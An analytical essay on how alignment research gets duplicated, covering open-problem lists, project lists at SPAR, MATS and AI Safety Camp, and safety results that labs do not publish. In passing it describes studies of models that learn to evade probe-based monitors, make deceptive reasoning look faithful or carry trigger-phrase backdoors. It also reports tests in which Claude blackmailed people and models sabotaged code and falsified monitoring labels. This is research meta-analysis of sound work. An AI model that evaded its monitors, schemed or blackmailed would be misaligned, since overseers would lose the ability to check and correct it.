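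OpenAI has given about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI reasons that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore new directions. It wants the outside work to be uncorrelated with what others are doing, so accidentally duplicating a lab's project would be a poor use of the money.

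A funder that receives two similar proposals can introduce the applicants, ask one to change their plan, or pay for both on purpose. It could help everyone else by publishing each grant's title and a short description on the day of the award, instead of waiting for the results. But each funder sees only its own applicants, and the labs do not need to apply for grants.

### Whether lists spread people out or crowd them together

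The usual argument for publishing agendas is that researchers who know what others are doing will choose something else. This holds for a survey or a group's own plan, but a list of open problems may increase duplication by drawing readers' attention to the same few questions.

A simple model shows the risk. Suppose *n* teams each pick one problem at random from *k* equally attractive ones, without knowing what the others have picked. On average, the number of different problems they work on is

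*k*(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If ten teams each choose one problem at random from 200 ideas of their own, they cover 9.8 different problems on average, so there is almost no duplication. If a well-known list narrows the choice to 20, they cover 8.0. If one problem on that list is so appealing that each team has a 50% chance of choosing it, they cover only about 5.4. These numbers are invented, and the model ignores important differences in the quality and breadth of problems. The 20 listed problems may be much better than the other 180, and a problem such as "reduce reconstruction error" is broad enough for five teams to try five different methods.

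The cases so far give some support to both views. Conjecture's list of next steps for sparse autoencoders led an outside team to do work that overlapped with Anthropic's. The ERA fellow's list of questions about inoculation prompting worked better, probably because the fellow took account of what other researchers had already answered.

Work on emergent misalignment is the closest thing alignment research has to a documented rush into one topic. A post listing open problems on the subject appeared in 2025. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a page on the shallow review's website, links to that post as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The page lists 17 papers, compared with 11 on written specifications for models' behaviour and four on filtering training data. Some of the 17 might not exist without the post, but the original finding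 would have attracted people anyway because it was surprising and easy to reproduce. The count doesn't show how many of the papers overlap. Someone could find out by matching each paper to the problem it addressed and checking when each team started.

### Whether more researchers means faster progress

How much crowding matters depends on what additional researchers would otherwise do. Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued for more parallel work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, is more doubtful. Soares claims that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's view, a talented newcomer tends to start a new direction and does little to speed up others.

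A standard formula from computing helps to locate the disagreement. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided among *n* times as many people, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

With four times as many people, progress is about 3.1 times as fast if *s* = 0.1, but only 1.6 times as fast if *s* = 0.5. Nobody knows the value of *s* for alignment, and it surely differs between topics.

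One reply to Soares is that researchers can combine their efforts on much empirical work, as the shared work on circuit tracing suggests. The 500 or more people in iterative alignment can't all be pursuing separate visions. This only partly answers Soares, who was concerned with people who open up new approaches to the whole problem. A researcher quoted in Arb Research's review describes a similar experience. Over ten years, research partners began with a sense of a common project and slowly drifted apart, although in the most recent spring the researcher's circle had unexpectedly started to converge.

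Another reply is that new directions are valuable even if they don't speed anyone up. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. Ten different approaches then have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten teams that pick the same approach from a list might still have only a 10% chance, since a flaw in it could defeat all of them. This is a strong argument for parallel work, but only if the projects really differ.

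If Soares is right about the people who set new directions, they have little risk of duplicating each other's work, and a published agenda would mainly help them find collaborators. Duplication is more likely in empirical work that builds easily on earlier results, because the next step is often obvious to several groups at once.

### When AI can attempt a listed problem

AI is changing how people respond when someone publishes an open problem. In 2026, two AI-assisted proofs of the same result appeared at almost the same time, and the mathematician Terence Tao warned that naming a promising problem now sets off a rush to solve it. Neither example concerns alignment research. The closest evidence from alignment is the 17 papers on emergent misalignment, but they don't show that AI tools caused that rush.

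The effect may be weaker in alignment. A mathematical problem usually has a precise statement, and other people or a proof-checking program can confirm a solution. The problem of finding the right way to break a network into parts has neither advantage. Alignment experiments can also need expensive training runs or access to a particular model, which an AI assistant can't supply.

The narrower problems are more likely to be duplicated. An item such as "repeat this test on three more public models" has a clear end point, and most of the work is code that an AI agent can write in an afternoon. Several readers of a new list could finish the same item in the same week, before any of them had announced that they had started. Each duplicate would waste perhaps a day or two of work and some computing time, but a student who had planned a ten-week project around that item would lose more.

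Small teams may also leave their best ideas off their agendas for fear of being scooped in such a rush, so other groups would not know that anyone was working on them.

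## Project lists at mentorship programmes

Mentorship programmes have to publish their project ideas early because applicants need to know what they would be working on. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, puts its project descriptions online about two months before the work begins. Anyone can see what more than a hundred small teams plan to do while those teams can still change their plans.

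### How an idea becomes a SPAR project

A SPAR project starts with a mentor, usually a researcher who wants help with an idea. In the spring 2026 round, according to SPAR's timetable, mentors sent in proposals between 5 November and 5 December, and the project list opened to applicants on 17 December. Mentors selected from the people who applied to their projects, and the research ran from 16 February to 16 May. Mentees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week and present their results at an online Demo Day.

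SPAR asks mentors for a project that fits into three months and has a clear way of reducing catastrophic risk. Its guidance does not mention checking whether another team is doing the same thing. This omission mattered less when SPAR offered fewer projects. It had 46 in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn, and 137 the following spring.

In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project had 249 applications and its least popular had five, according to its *Advice for applying*. To spread applicants out, SPAR's website puts a badge on projects with fewer applications, but it has no badge for projects that are similar to each other.

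A warning about overlap before a project starts could save a lot of work. For a 13-week project, the earlier formula with *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 2 gives a saving of 5.8 weeks, or 58 hours for a mentee working ten hours a week.

### What an entry shows

An entry on SPAR's list gives a title, the mentors and their affiliations, a summary and some topic tags. Some summaries are much more specific than others. David Africa's entry, on making models less prone to flattery and jailbreaks, cites two earlier methods that train a model to be consistent in its outputs or its activations, and proposes doing the same with attention. A researcher working on something similar could tell at once whether the projects overlap. Dmitry Manning-Coe's entry on "temporal crosscoders" describes them only as a new kind of sparse autoencoder for reasoning models, and that description might fit several projects.

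Few summaries specify which language model the team will use. The list does not show whether a mentor found any mentees, whether the work started, or what came of it. Readers learn about earlier attempts only if the mentor mentions them. Georg Lange, for example, describes a previous SPAR project whose agents explained single features. At least one entry refers to a longer proposal, so applicants can sometimes read more than the summary.

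### Eight projects on one topic

Detecting deception and other hidden misbehaviour from a model's internal activity is a popular topic, so it makes a useful check. Nineteen of the 137 entries are tagged "mechanistic interpretability", and on a fairly generous reading, eight of those are about this kind of detection.

| Mentors | What they want to find out | What they plan to examine |
|---|---|---|
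| Song and Sun | Whether an AI agent is about to deceive or seek power | Internal patterns they call "misalignment vectors" |
| Gupta | Whether a model can hide its thoughts from a probe | Activations |
| Shenk | Whether a model is planning for the long term without disclosing it | Activations, using probes |
| Balasubramanian | Whether a model is behaving unsafely | Circuits, analysed by AI agents |
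| Hopman | Whether a model is becoming more likely to scheme, or secretly work against its developers | The probability of a scheming response |
| Giulianelli and Arghal | Whether an agent acts against its own beliefs | Behaviour and internal activity |
| Li | Whether small, compressed networks contain "deceptive" features | Sparse features |
| Raval | Whether misbehaviour triggered by certain phrases can be detected | Models trained to misbehave |

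The table is an illustration and can't measure duplication in the field. Another reader might leave out Hopman's project, which is closer to studying outputs, or add Robert Krzyzanowski's project on how models hide their reasoning.

Most of the eight differ in ways that matter. Song and Sun's project and Shenk's both look for patterns in activations, but a detector for long-term planning should also respond to an honest five-year plan. The teams might share code or data but would still be answering different questions. Hopman's method estimates the probability of scheming directly. If a model schemes once in every thousand responses, a test that samples 20 responses has about a 98% chance of finding no scheming, whereas a direct estimate could show the probability rising from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

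Gupta's project more closely resembles two projects outside SPAR. In the same season, Adrians Skapars led a project at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers form teams around a proposed project. Skapars's plan, *Testing and Improving the Generalisation of Probe-Based Monitors*, covers whether models can break their own monitors when told to, and how much instruction they need. Alex Terre had already worked on evasion at MATS in summer 2025. According to Terre's abstract, models can learn to evade monitors they have not encountered before, without seeing the monitors' outputs or internals.

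Gupta and Skapars asked much the same question, and their programmes overlapped for about nine weeks. It is less clear whether they ran the same experiments, because Gupta's summary mentions two categories of work without describing them, and Skapars expected to narrow the project to whichever of three questions looked most promising. Terre's result covers models trained to evade monitors, so it answers part of Gupta's question but leaves open what a model can do when merely asked to evade them.

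The clearest overlap involves circuits. Balasubramanian wanted AI agents to read circuits and detect unsafe behaviour. Lange, also at SPAR, wanted agents to read attribution graphs and explain them in plain language. Konstantinos Krampis's project on AI Safety Camp's list would have agents collect graphs from Neuronpedia and look for patterns that recur across prompts. The final products differ, but all three teams would first need an agent that can find the important parts of a graph with thousands of nodes, and they could have built that part once and shared it. Lange's project isn't among the eight because its summary doesn't mention detection, so someone who searched only for detection projects would have missed it.

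Two other SPAR projects, by Shivam Raval and Iván Arcuschin Moreno, use steering vectors to change how openly a model reasons. Arcuschin Moreno wanted to make models mention more of the factors behind their answers. Raval wanted to show that reasoning could be made to look faithful while being deceptive, and to use the result to build better safeguards. These are different questions, but if the same direction in the activations controls both effects, one team could start from the other's vectors.

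Projects on a crowded topic aren't necessarily duplicating each other by accident. Three entries concern inoculation prompting or the related method of recontextualisation, and Daniel Tan mentors all three. Victor Gillioz and Ariana Azarbal, who advised the other original group, each co-mentor one. The two groups found each other too late in 2025, but people from both are now planning projects together.

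### A repeated result at AI Safety Camp

The spring 2026 lists don't show whether any of these teams repeated each other's results, but one earlier project did repeat another group's result. From January to mid-February 2025, Raval and three teammates at AI Safety Camp tested whether linear probes could detect deception. They found that probes were competitive with a language model that reads the text and judges whether it is deceptive. AI Safety Camp (2025) describes this result as in line with a concurrent paper from Apollo Research.

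That paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, appeared in February 2025. Apollo's researchers trained a probe on pairs of contrasting statements, averaged its score over the words in each response, and tested it on more complicated cases in which a Llama model sometimes deceives. When the camp began, neither group could have learned of the other's result from a published paper.

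The repetition took only about six part-time weeks and was probably worthwhile, though a team hoping to publish something new might find it less so. It gave early support to a result that other people were about to build on, and the team then spent two months on other questions, such as which kinds of probe work best and whether the same features can steer a model.

Later work also shows why project lists should include outcomes. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of using a model's internals to predict harmful text or actions, and all three gave negative results. As the title suggests, a probe may detect that a model is in a tempting situation without showing what the model will do next. Song and Sun's project needed to make that distinction. If their team ran into the same problem, the next team could not learn that from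 the SPAR list.

### What the three programmes publish

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars) publishes much less about its projects before they start. Mentors describe their interests and suggest possible topics, and the details come later. The MATS page *Tomek Korbak* lists training AI agents to be more honest as an example project. According to the MATS page *Neev Parikh*, applicants interested in less defined projects should be able to write their own proposals, with milestones. An outsider can learn from these pages whom to contact, but can't check for a specific overlap.

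MATS is more informative once the work is under way or finished. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) published abstracts of its scholars' talks and posters. The programme had 98 scholars and 57 mentors. Every scholar contributed to the poster session, so the list is less biased towards successes than a list of papers would be. One abstract reports some evidence that a model could learn to introspect in a narrow setting, but no generalisation beyond it. Another mentions that the team changed its training data partway through.

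The list also included Gillioz's and Azarbal's work on changing training prompts to reduce reward hacking, an idea closely related to inoculation prompting. MATS posted the list before an application deadline of 2 October, so the idea was public shortly before the two inoculation prompting papers came out, but far too late to divide the work.

AI Safety Camp publishes the most in advance. Project leads write a plan that covers the steps, the expected output, the risks and what to do if something goes wrong. For the 2026 camp, the organisers intended to post the accepted plans on 25 October, 11 weeks before work started. Leads don't need an original idea, but they have to cite anyone whose idea they use. The organisers and some former leads comment on drafts, and so have a chance to notice overlaps.

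Like SPAR's guidance, the AI Safety Camp template has no question about similar projects, but Skapars addressed the problem anyway in a plan that cites earlier work on seven uses of probes. If the team found nearly identical research, it would contact the other researchers about working together, or switch from testing probes to applying them. Skapars thought such overlap was unlikely because there was so much left to investigate.

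| | SPAR | MATS | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | A short summary of each project | Mentors' interests and example projects | A full plan for each project |
| Afterwards | A list of Demo Day projects | Abstracts of talks and posters | Summaries of what teams produced |
| Unfinished or abandoned work | Not marked on the project list | Some changes of plan mentioned | Some stuck or inconclusive work described |

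The camp's 2025 summaries are unusually frank. One team got stuck while training a tool for comparing features across layers, and suggested how somebody else could continue. It also reported that its experiments on the errors of sparse autoencoders were inconclusive. Outcomes like these would rarely be enough for a paper, but knowing about them would help anyone planning similar work.

SPAR's public records are harder to follow from start to finish. SPAR listed 46 projects for its spring 2025 round and presented more than 40 at the Demo Day in May. In its autumn announcement, SPAR promised more than 80 projects, and Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) later advertised more than 90 in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*. The list had evidently changed, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show how many projects people dropped.

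### Why there is no common list

No public list appears to cover upcoming projects at all three programmes. The broader lists serve other purposes. *Mentor*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, advertises SPAR as a whole without listing its individual projects. Garg's comparison of four programmes sorts their projects by theme, and Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer collects tools, papers and replications. Gupta would not learn from any of these that Skapars was about to study the same question.

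AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* planned for about 40 projects, so a simple list combining them with SPAR's would have had fewer than 200 entries. The list would need some care because the same person sometimes runs related projects at two programmes. Justin Shenk led work on detecting a model's planning horizon at both SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and Joel Christoph led work on markets for computing permits at both. Counting these as independent projects would overstate the duplication.

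Deciding where to stop searching is harder. The University of Oxford has offered master's students a project on how activation monitors fail and how someone might attack them, which is close to Gupta's and Skapars's questions. A BASE fellowship project, described in *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, looked for signs inside models that a group of agents was being led towards an unsafe action. Published work is easier to find. For example, Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists the Apollo paper and its authors.

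Even a list of every mentorship project would leave out work inside other organisations. One person moving into AI governance and biosecurity read project descriptions from SPAR and another fellowship, talked to several experts, and spent time planning a study. Somebody at another organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic, but the work was not public and none of the experts knew about it.

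That person later suggested that people who take up an idea from a public list should add a dated comment to it, so that others could ask whether the work was still going on. Individuals already do this occasionally. A forum user who proposed an experiment on detecting hidden computation added that they might run it themselves, and invited anyone interested to message them to avoid duplicating the work. Such a note is quick to write, but it helps only people who read the same thread.

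### Mentors who work at labs

A mentor at a lab may know of unpublished results and can help students avoid repeating them without revealing them. Before proposing a project, the mentor can leave out questions the lab has already answered. If a student brings several ideas, the mentor can recommend the one least likely to repeat internal work. Later, the mentor can suggest another model or a different test.

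Neel Nanda supervised Kantamneni and Engels's study of sparse autoencoders at MATS around the time his own team at Google DeepMind was testing the same method. He could have kept the two projects from duplicating each other, but their write-ups don't show that anyone planned this.

Confidentiality limits how well mentors can steer students away from repeating a lab's internal work. A mentor who can't explain why an idea is a poor choice may fail to persuade a student who likes it. The advice can also reveal confidential information, because a student who proposes five ideas and meets unexplained resistance to one might guess that the lab has already tried it. Depending on the lab's rules, a careful mentor may sometimes have to let a student repeat internal work.

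Lab mentors also know only part of their own company's research, and they supervise few SPAR projects. Two mentors on the spring 2026 list, Rishub Jain and Elizaveta Tennant, give Google DeepMind as an affiliation. No mentor is listed as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, although six projects have mentors from Anthropic's fellowship programme. MATS had more help from lab mentors in summer 2025, when Nanda alone supervised four of the interpretability projects. But its list doesn't give mentors' employers, so outsiders have to know already which mentors work at labs.

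SPAR lets lab staff propose any project within its focus areas, whereas junior graduate students have to stay close to their existing research. SPAR could ask lab mentors to mark any other proposals they would advise changing, without giving reasons. This would raise the same confidentiality problem, because a mark could reveal an internal result, so mentors would also need to mark some projects for ordinary reasons.

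### Stale lists, scooping and practice for beginners

Project lists go out of date quickly. SPAR expected its spring 2026 round to be the only one until autumn, so anyone reading that round's list in the summer would have been looking at projects that had already ended. The fixed dates at least make this obvious, unlike an undated list of ideas. SPAR also requires a midterm and a final report from each team, so its organisers should already know what happened. They could add a one-line outcome to each entry, which would take less than twelve hours for the whole list if each entry took five minutes.

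Mentors may worry more about being scooped, because a public entry gives strangers about two months to start the project first. A short summary reveals less than a full plan but is less useful to somebody checking for an overlap. Skapars's plan names the datasets, existing code and possible experiments. Those details would help a rival as much as they would help another team see that the two should talk.

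A researcher who hires for AI governance jobs has relayed the view that people almost never really get scooped, because their projects usually differ in some important way, but was unsure whether to agree. The comment was about governance research, where two policy papers on the same question can reach different recommendations. Teams that run the same probe on the same model have less room to differ, although Raval's team found plenty to do after the Apollo paper appeared.

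The best argument for tolerating duplication is that beginners learn from it. AI Safety Camp describes itself as primarily a learning-by-doing programme, and SPAR recommends replicating papers as preparation for technical projects. If the training makes 80% of a 13-week project worthwhile even when someone else is doing the same work, duplication wastes 2.6 weeks. An advance warning that leads to two weeks of coordination would therefore save only 0.6 weeks. For many first projects, it may be best to continue despite the overlap.

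But beginners learn more from a replication when they know it is one. They can compare their results with the original's and work out why they differ, as Raval's team could do once Apollo had published. A student who unknowingly duplicates an unfinished project has nothing to compare with, and may have turned down another project hoping to find something new. Mentors can avoid that disappointment by telling applicants about similar work before they choose a project.

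## Safety results that AI labs do not publish

Project lists, agendas and surveys rarely cover work that a company has kept internal. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described unpublished research at all three, but have given little idea of how much there is. Evidence that outsiders rediscover this research is even harder to find.

### What people at the labs have described

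Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for about a year, helped launch its coding agent, Codex, and left in June 2025. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, posted that July, French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, that most of their work "isn't published", and that the company should do more to get it out. The work focused on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). French-Owen worked on products and was describing the safety teams from the outside.

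Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account in an online discussion of that post. Gao wrote that the company publishes most of its research on x-risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that the work it doesn't publish is usually practical. Gao also thought there wasn't much x-risk research to begin with.

Both of them could be right. Suppose a lab finishes 90 projects on practical risks and publishes 18, and finishes ten on extreme risks and publishes eight. It has published only 26 of its 100 projects, but it has published most of its work on extreme risks. This invented example shows why French-Owen's remark is weak evidence that OpenAI has many unpublished alignment results. OpenAI may still have some unpublished results that are relevant to alignment, because a classifier that catches abusive requests uses much the same methods as one that catches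 a scheming model.

Other people had more trouble publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a MATS participant, collects several accounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher there said the number of approval steps had grown and that it was much harder to publish about a problem without offering a solution. But a former technical employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Gao had never met any pushback, but admitted to being unusually willing to ignore incentives. Gao had also heard from trusted people that OpenAI had probably blocked some publications about existential risk.

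Similar complaints go back further. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, believed the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research and left in October 2024, found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. The researcher in the headline left in 2025 over economic research, so that departure is not evidence about alignment work.

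After French-Owen wrote, OpenAI opened its alignment blog in December 2025 and, in October 2026, fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three said they feared that the dispute, which was not about a research paper, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It could also make their former colleagues more careful about mentioning unpublished work to outsiders.

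Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's publication rules mainly from the press. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

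These reports cover AI research in general, and it is unclear how often the embargo applied to alignment papers. DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders that same year. In December 2025, a co-author of one of the alignment team's papers still mentioned Google's "internal publication restrictions" in the comments under *Announcing*. Google has since overhauled DeepMind's research strategy, as PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes, and it is unclear whether the six-month rule still applies.

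*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covers a separate complaint, in which 60 UK lawmakers protested the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a report informs the public about one finished model, so its delay doesn't show that DeepMind was withholding research findings.

Two unnamed Anthropic researchers gave the essay's writer similar accounts, one in late 2023 and the other in 2025. The first described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, but added that Anthropic did not publish everything. The second said researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but often weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up. The best evidence for 2026 is the company's published work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 19 posts for the first seven months of 2026, compared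 with 21 for the same months of 2025. This suggests that Anthropic did not suddenly become more secretive, although outsiders cannot compare the posts with the work that stayed internal.

### Why results stay internal

People have proposed at least six reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Reason | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up takes too long | Anthropic staff, and the labs' own explanations of their blogs | Strong |
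| Papers bring little reward | Gao's account of OpenAI | First-hand, but from one person |
| Commercial value | DeepMind scientists who spoke to the Financial Times | Strong for AI research in general, weak for alignment |
| Reputation | Former OpenAI staff, and the reports about DeepMind | Fairly strong, though people's experiences differ |
| Legal review | Lawyers' part in answering an outside evaluator's questions | Weak for research papers |
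| Possible misuse | Anthropic staff, in general terms | Plausible, with few concrete examples |

Lack of time is probably the most common reason work goes unpublished. A team that has settled a question for its own purposes still has to run comparisons, tidy its code and explain the background before it can publish, while colleagues want help with the next model. The essay on closed-door research is often cited for its darker suggestions, but its writer also thinks that most unpublished lab results are either too small and incremental or would take too long to write up.

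Researchers can get little reward for the extra work of writing up their results. Gao said OpenAI values deploying safety measures more than publishing papers, and expected fewer promotions for working on long-term alignment. French-Owen noticed that researchers there chose problems that intrigued them and tended to ignore anything that seemed boring or already solved. Writing up a finished result is likely to seem boring to them, and the problem is likely to seem already solved.

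Labs have a stronger commercial reason to withhold some safety results than others. A lab that learns how to stop a model from cheating on programming tests also has a better programming product, and its competitors would want to use the same method. Gao reported that OpenAI actively encourages safety work that also improves a model's abilities, which means that more of its safety work has commercial value. But researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with advisers from the company, published inoculation prompting, which reduces cheating on programming tests.

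The essay uses "safety hoarding" to mean delaying important safety research for commercial gain. A lab might want customers to see it as the only safe one, or want a head start when governments tighten the rules. It might also hide a safety method it considers too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. The writer offers these as possible motives and does not show that any lab has acted on them. The best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with people who work in it, some of whom regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company. However, crash data is expensive to collect because it requires so much driving, whereas a rival can often reproduce an alignment finding with a public model and a few days of computing, so a lab would gain less by hiding one.

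Concern about reputation has better support, since several former OpenAI employees describe it from their own experience. Many news articles did attack Anthropic after it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and one reader of the essay saw this as punishment for being open. Anthropic has continued to publish such results, including case studies in July 2026 of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI.

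The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model that anyone can use, but it rarely justifies silence about a whole topic. Anthropic, for example, has published a collection of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors and a study of how an attacker might corrupt the training data of its safety classifiers. Another worry is that future models will learn from safety papers how to behave badly or evade tests. Alex Turner suggests excluding such papers from training data so that researchers can continue to publish them.

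### Whether outsiders rediscover lab results

Documenting a rediscovery requires knowing when the lab had the result and when the outsider found it. In cryptography, for example, both dates are known for the method now called RSA encryption. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked it out in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1977 without knowing about Cocks's work, which GCHQ made public in 1997.

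No alignment case with such clear dates on both sides seems to be widely known. Even the essay on safety hoarding, which warns about duplicated work, gives no such example.

The training of sparse autoencoders comes fairly close. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their method for resetting features that had stopped activating. Six months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the team no longer needed it. Fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training, even though the team had gone up to several million features. The team thought its most important change was to the L1 penalty. Instead of fixing the length of every feature's direction, as before, the new method let the lengths vary and charged for strength multiplied by length:

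penalty = *λ*(|*c*₁|‖*d*₁‖ + |*c*₂|‖*d*₂‖ + … + |*c*ₘ|‖*d*ₘ‖)

Here *c* is a feature's strength, *d* is its direction and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A strength of 2 on a direction of length 1 gives a penalty of 2*λ*, and so does a strength of 0.2 on a direction of length 10, so making the directions longer does not reduce the penalty.

Anyone who spent March 2024 improving the resetting method was probably working on a problem that Anthropic had already found a way to avoid. The update doesn't give a date for the discovery, so Anthropic could have published the new method a week or five months after finding it. The case counts as a documented rediscovery only if an outside group found the same penalty in the meantime.

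French-Owen's account of OpenAI is indirect evidence that rediscovery happens. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed inside the company before it decided to launch one, and French-Owen first worked on a project that resembled another team's. The shared code contained about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as running agents. These were products and tools rather than alignment results, but their makers repeated each other's work even though they shared an employer and a chat system, so outsiders with similar ideas and no access to that system surely repeat some of it too. Publishing everything would not end duplication, since people miss work that they are allowed to see.

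Clear cases of an outsider duplicating a lab's unpublished work rarely come to light, because the lab has to say publicly that it got the result first. Its researchers have little to gain from that. They would seem to be claiming credit for something they had chosen not to share, they might be breaking a confidentiality rule, and they could not prove the claim without releasing dated internal documents. If they say nothing, the outsider's paper looks original, and if the lab quickly publishes its own version, readers will take the two papers for a simultaneous discovery.

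For the same reasons, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose outsiders rediscover 20 lab results in a year, and each rediscovery has a 5% chance of leading to a public statement by the lab. The chance of seeing no statements is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each rediscovery had a 50% chance instead, the chance of seeing none would be about one in a million. Nobody knows the real probability of a statement, but it is probably low given the incentives.

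The essay proposes that independent auditors examine labs' safety research under confidentiality agreements. These auditors could compare dated internal reports with later outside papers and publish only the number of matches. Even a count from one lab, for one year and one topic, would be more informative than any of the testimony so far.

### What informal lab notes cover

If the main obstacle is the effort of writing a paper, a lab can lower its standards for what it posts. Anthropic's interpretability team does this in its *Circuits Updates*, which include minor points it never expects to turn into papers. The team asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

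Besides the new training method, the April 2024 issue included advice on dividing a computing budget between more features and longer training. It also described a preliminary experiment in which Jack Lindsey switched features off or doubled their strength. These changes disturbed the model's predictions more than comparable random changes did, which suggests that the model uses the features.

One note from Anthropic proposed training sparse autoencoders on how strongly each feature affects the model's output, as well as on the model's activations, which are all that ordinary ones learn from. The team had tried this briefly on a one-layer model, where the features looked about as good as usual. They did not expect to return to the idea for a few months and suggested that someone else might like to investigate it in the meantime. Outsiders could see what the lab had tried and found, and how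 long the topic would probably stay free. But the note gave them no way to tell each other who had taken it up, so several could have started at once.

Anthropic had recently estimated features' effects on a model's output to find circuits. In the same issue, it pointed out that Sam Marks and colleagues had used a similar approach in a paper on circuits of sparse features. Both groups had made their work public quickly, so a third group did not need to reinvent the approach.

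Notes like these mattered a great deal because the field was small. Anthropic estimated at the time that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, and its own team had 17 people. One company's decisions about what to write up therefore applied to about a third of the field's full-time researchers.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 contains one research note, from its fellowship programme. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a separate set of features for every word fragment, so a 500-fragment answer with 50 active features at each position gives a reader 25,000 activations to look through. Kevin Der and colleagues first averaged the model's activations over the whole answer, which would leave 50. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic,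 while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Der and colleagues also reported where their method did worse. A judge model picked the right answer from ten candidates 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a full description 77% of the time. People who want to build on the idea will find the first comparison at least as useful as the second.

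Anthropic's alignment team modelled its blog on these updates. Some entries announce full papers, and others help people repeat earlier work. In December 2025, for instance, the team released an open-source copy of a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. The original study came out in March, so outsiders who wanted such a model had to wait nine months or build one themselves.

OpenAI set a somewhat higher bar for its *Alignment Research Blog*, which opened on 1 December 2025 with an introduction and two technical posts. It wants entries to be "rigorous research contributions", even when the ideas are at an early stage. A failed experiment with one training run would fit more easily into Anthropic's updates. In November 2026 the blog's front page showed a method for choosing which conversations to use in safety tests, the kind of practical work that French-Owen said was rarely published.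 It also showed Pachocki's essay on the direction of alignment research, which is a statement by the company's chief scientist rather than a lab notebook entry.

Google DeepMind's alignment researchers mostly put their informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One of them argued that a separate company site does more for the company's reputation than for readers. When work is spread across several outlets, anyone trying to avoid duplication has to spend time searching them all. After a reader asked, OpenAI's launch team agreed to cross-post its entries to the forums, which should reduce that time.

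Informal notes take less work to publish, but labs still have other reasons to withhold results. Managers still have to approve a result they consider commercially valuable or embarrassing, however short the write-up. The detailed results in Anthropic's April 2024 note on training came from small models with one or four layers, and a lab is likely to be more guarded about the models it sells.

Notes can also mention work without reporting its results. In the same issue, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that Anthropic had spent years trying to get rid of layernorm, a step inside language models that rescales activations and makes circuits harder to analyse. They did not describe what the team had tried. An outsider with an idea for removing layernorm would learn that the problem was hard and that Anthropic had probably tested the obvious solutions, but not whether it had tested their idea.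 They could have checked this if the note had included a one-line description of each failed attempt.

### When repeating secret work is useful

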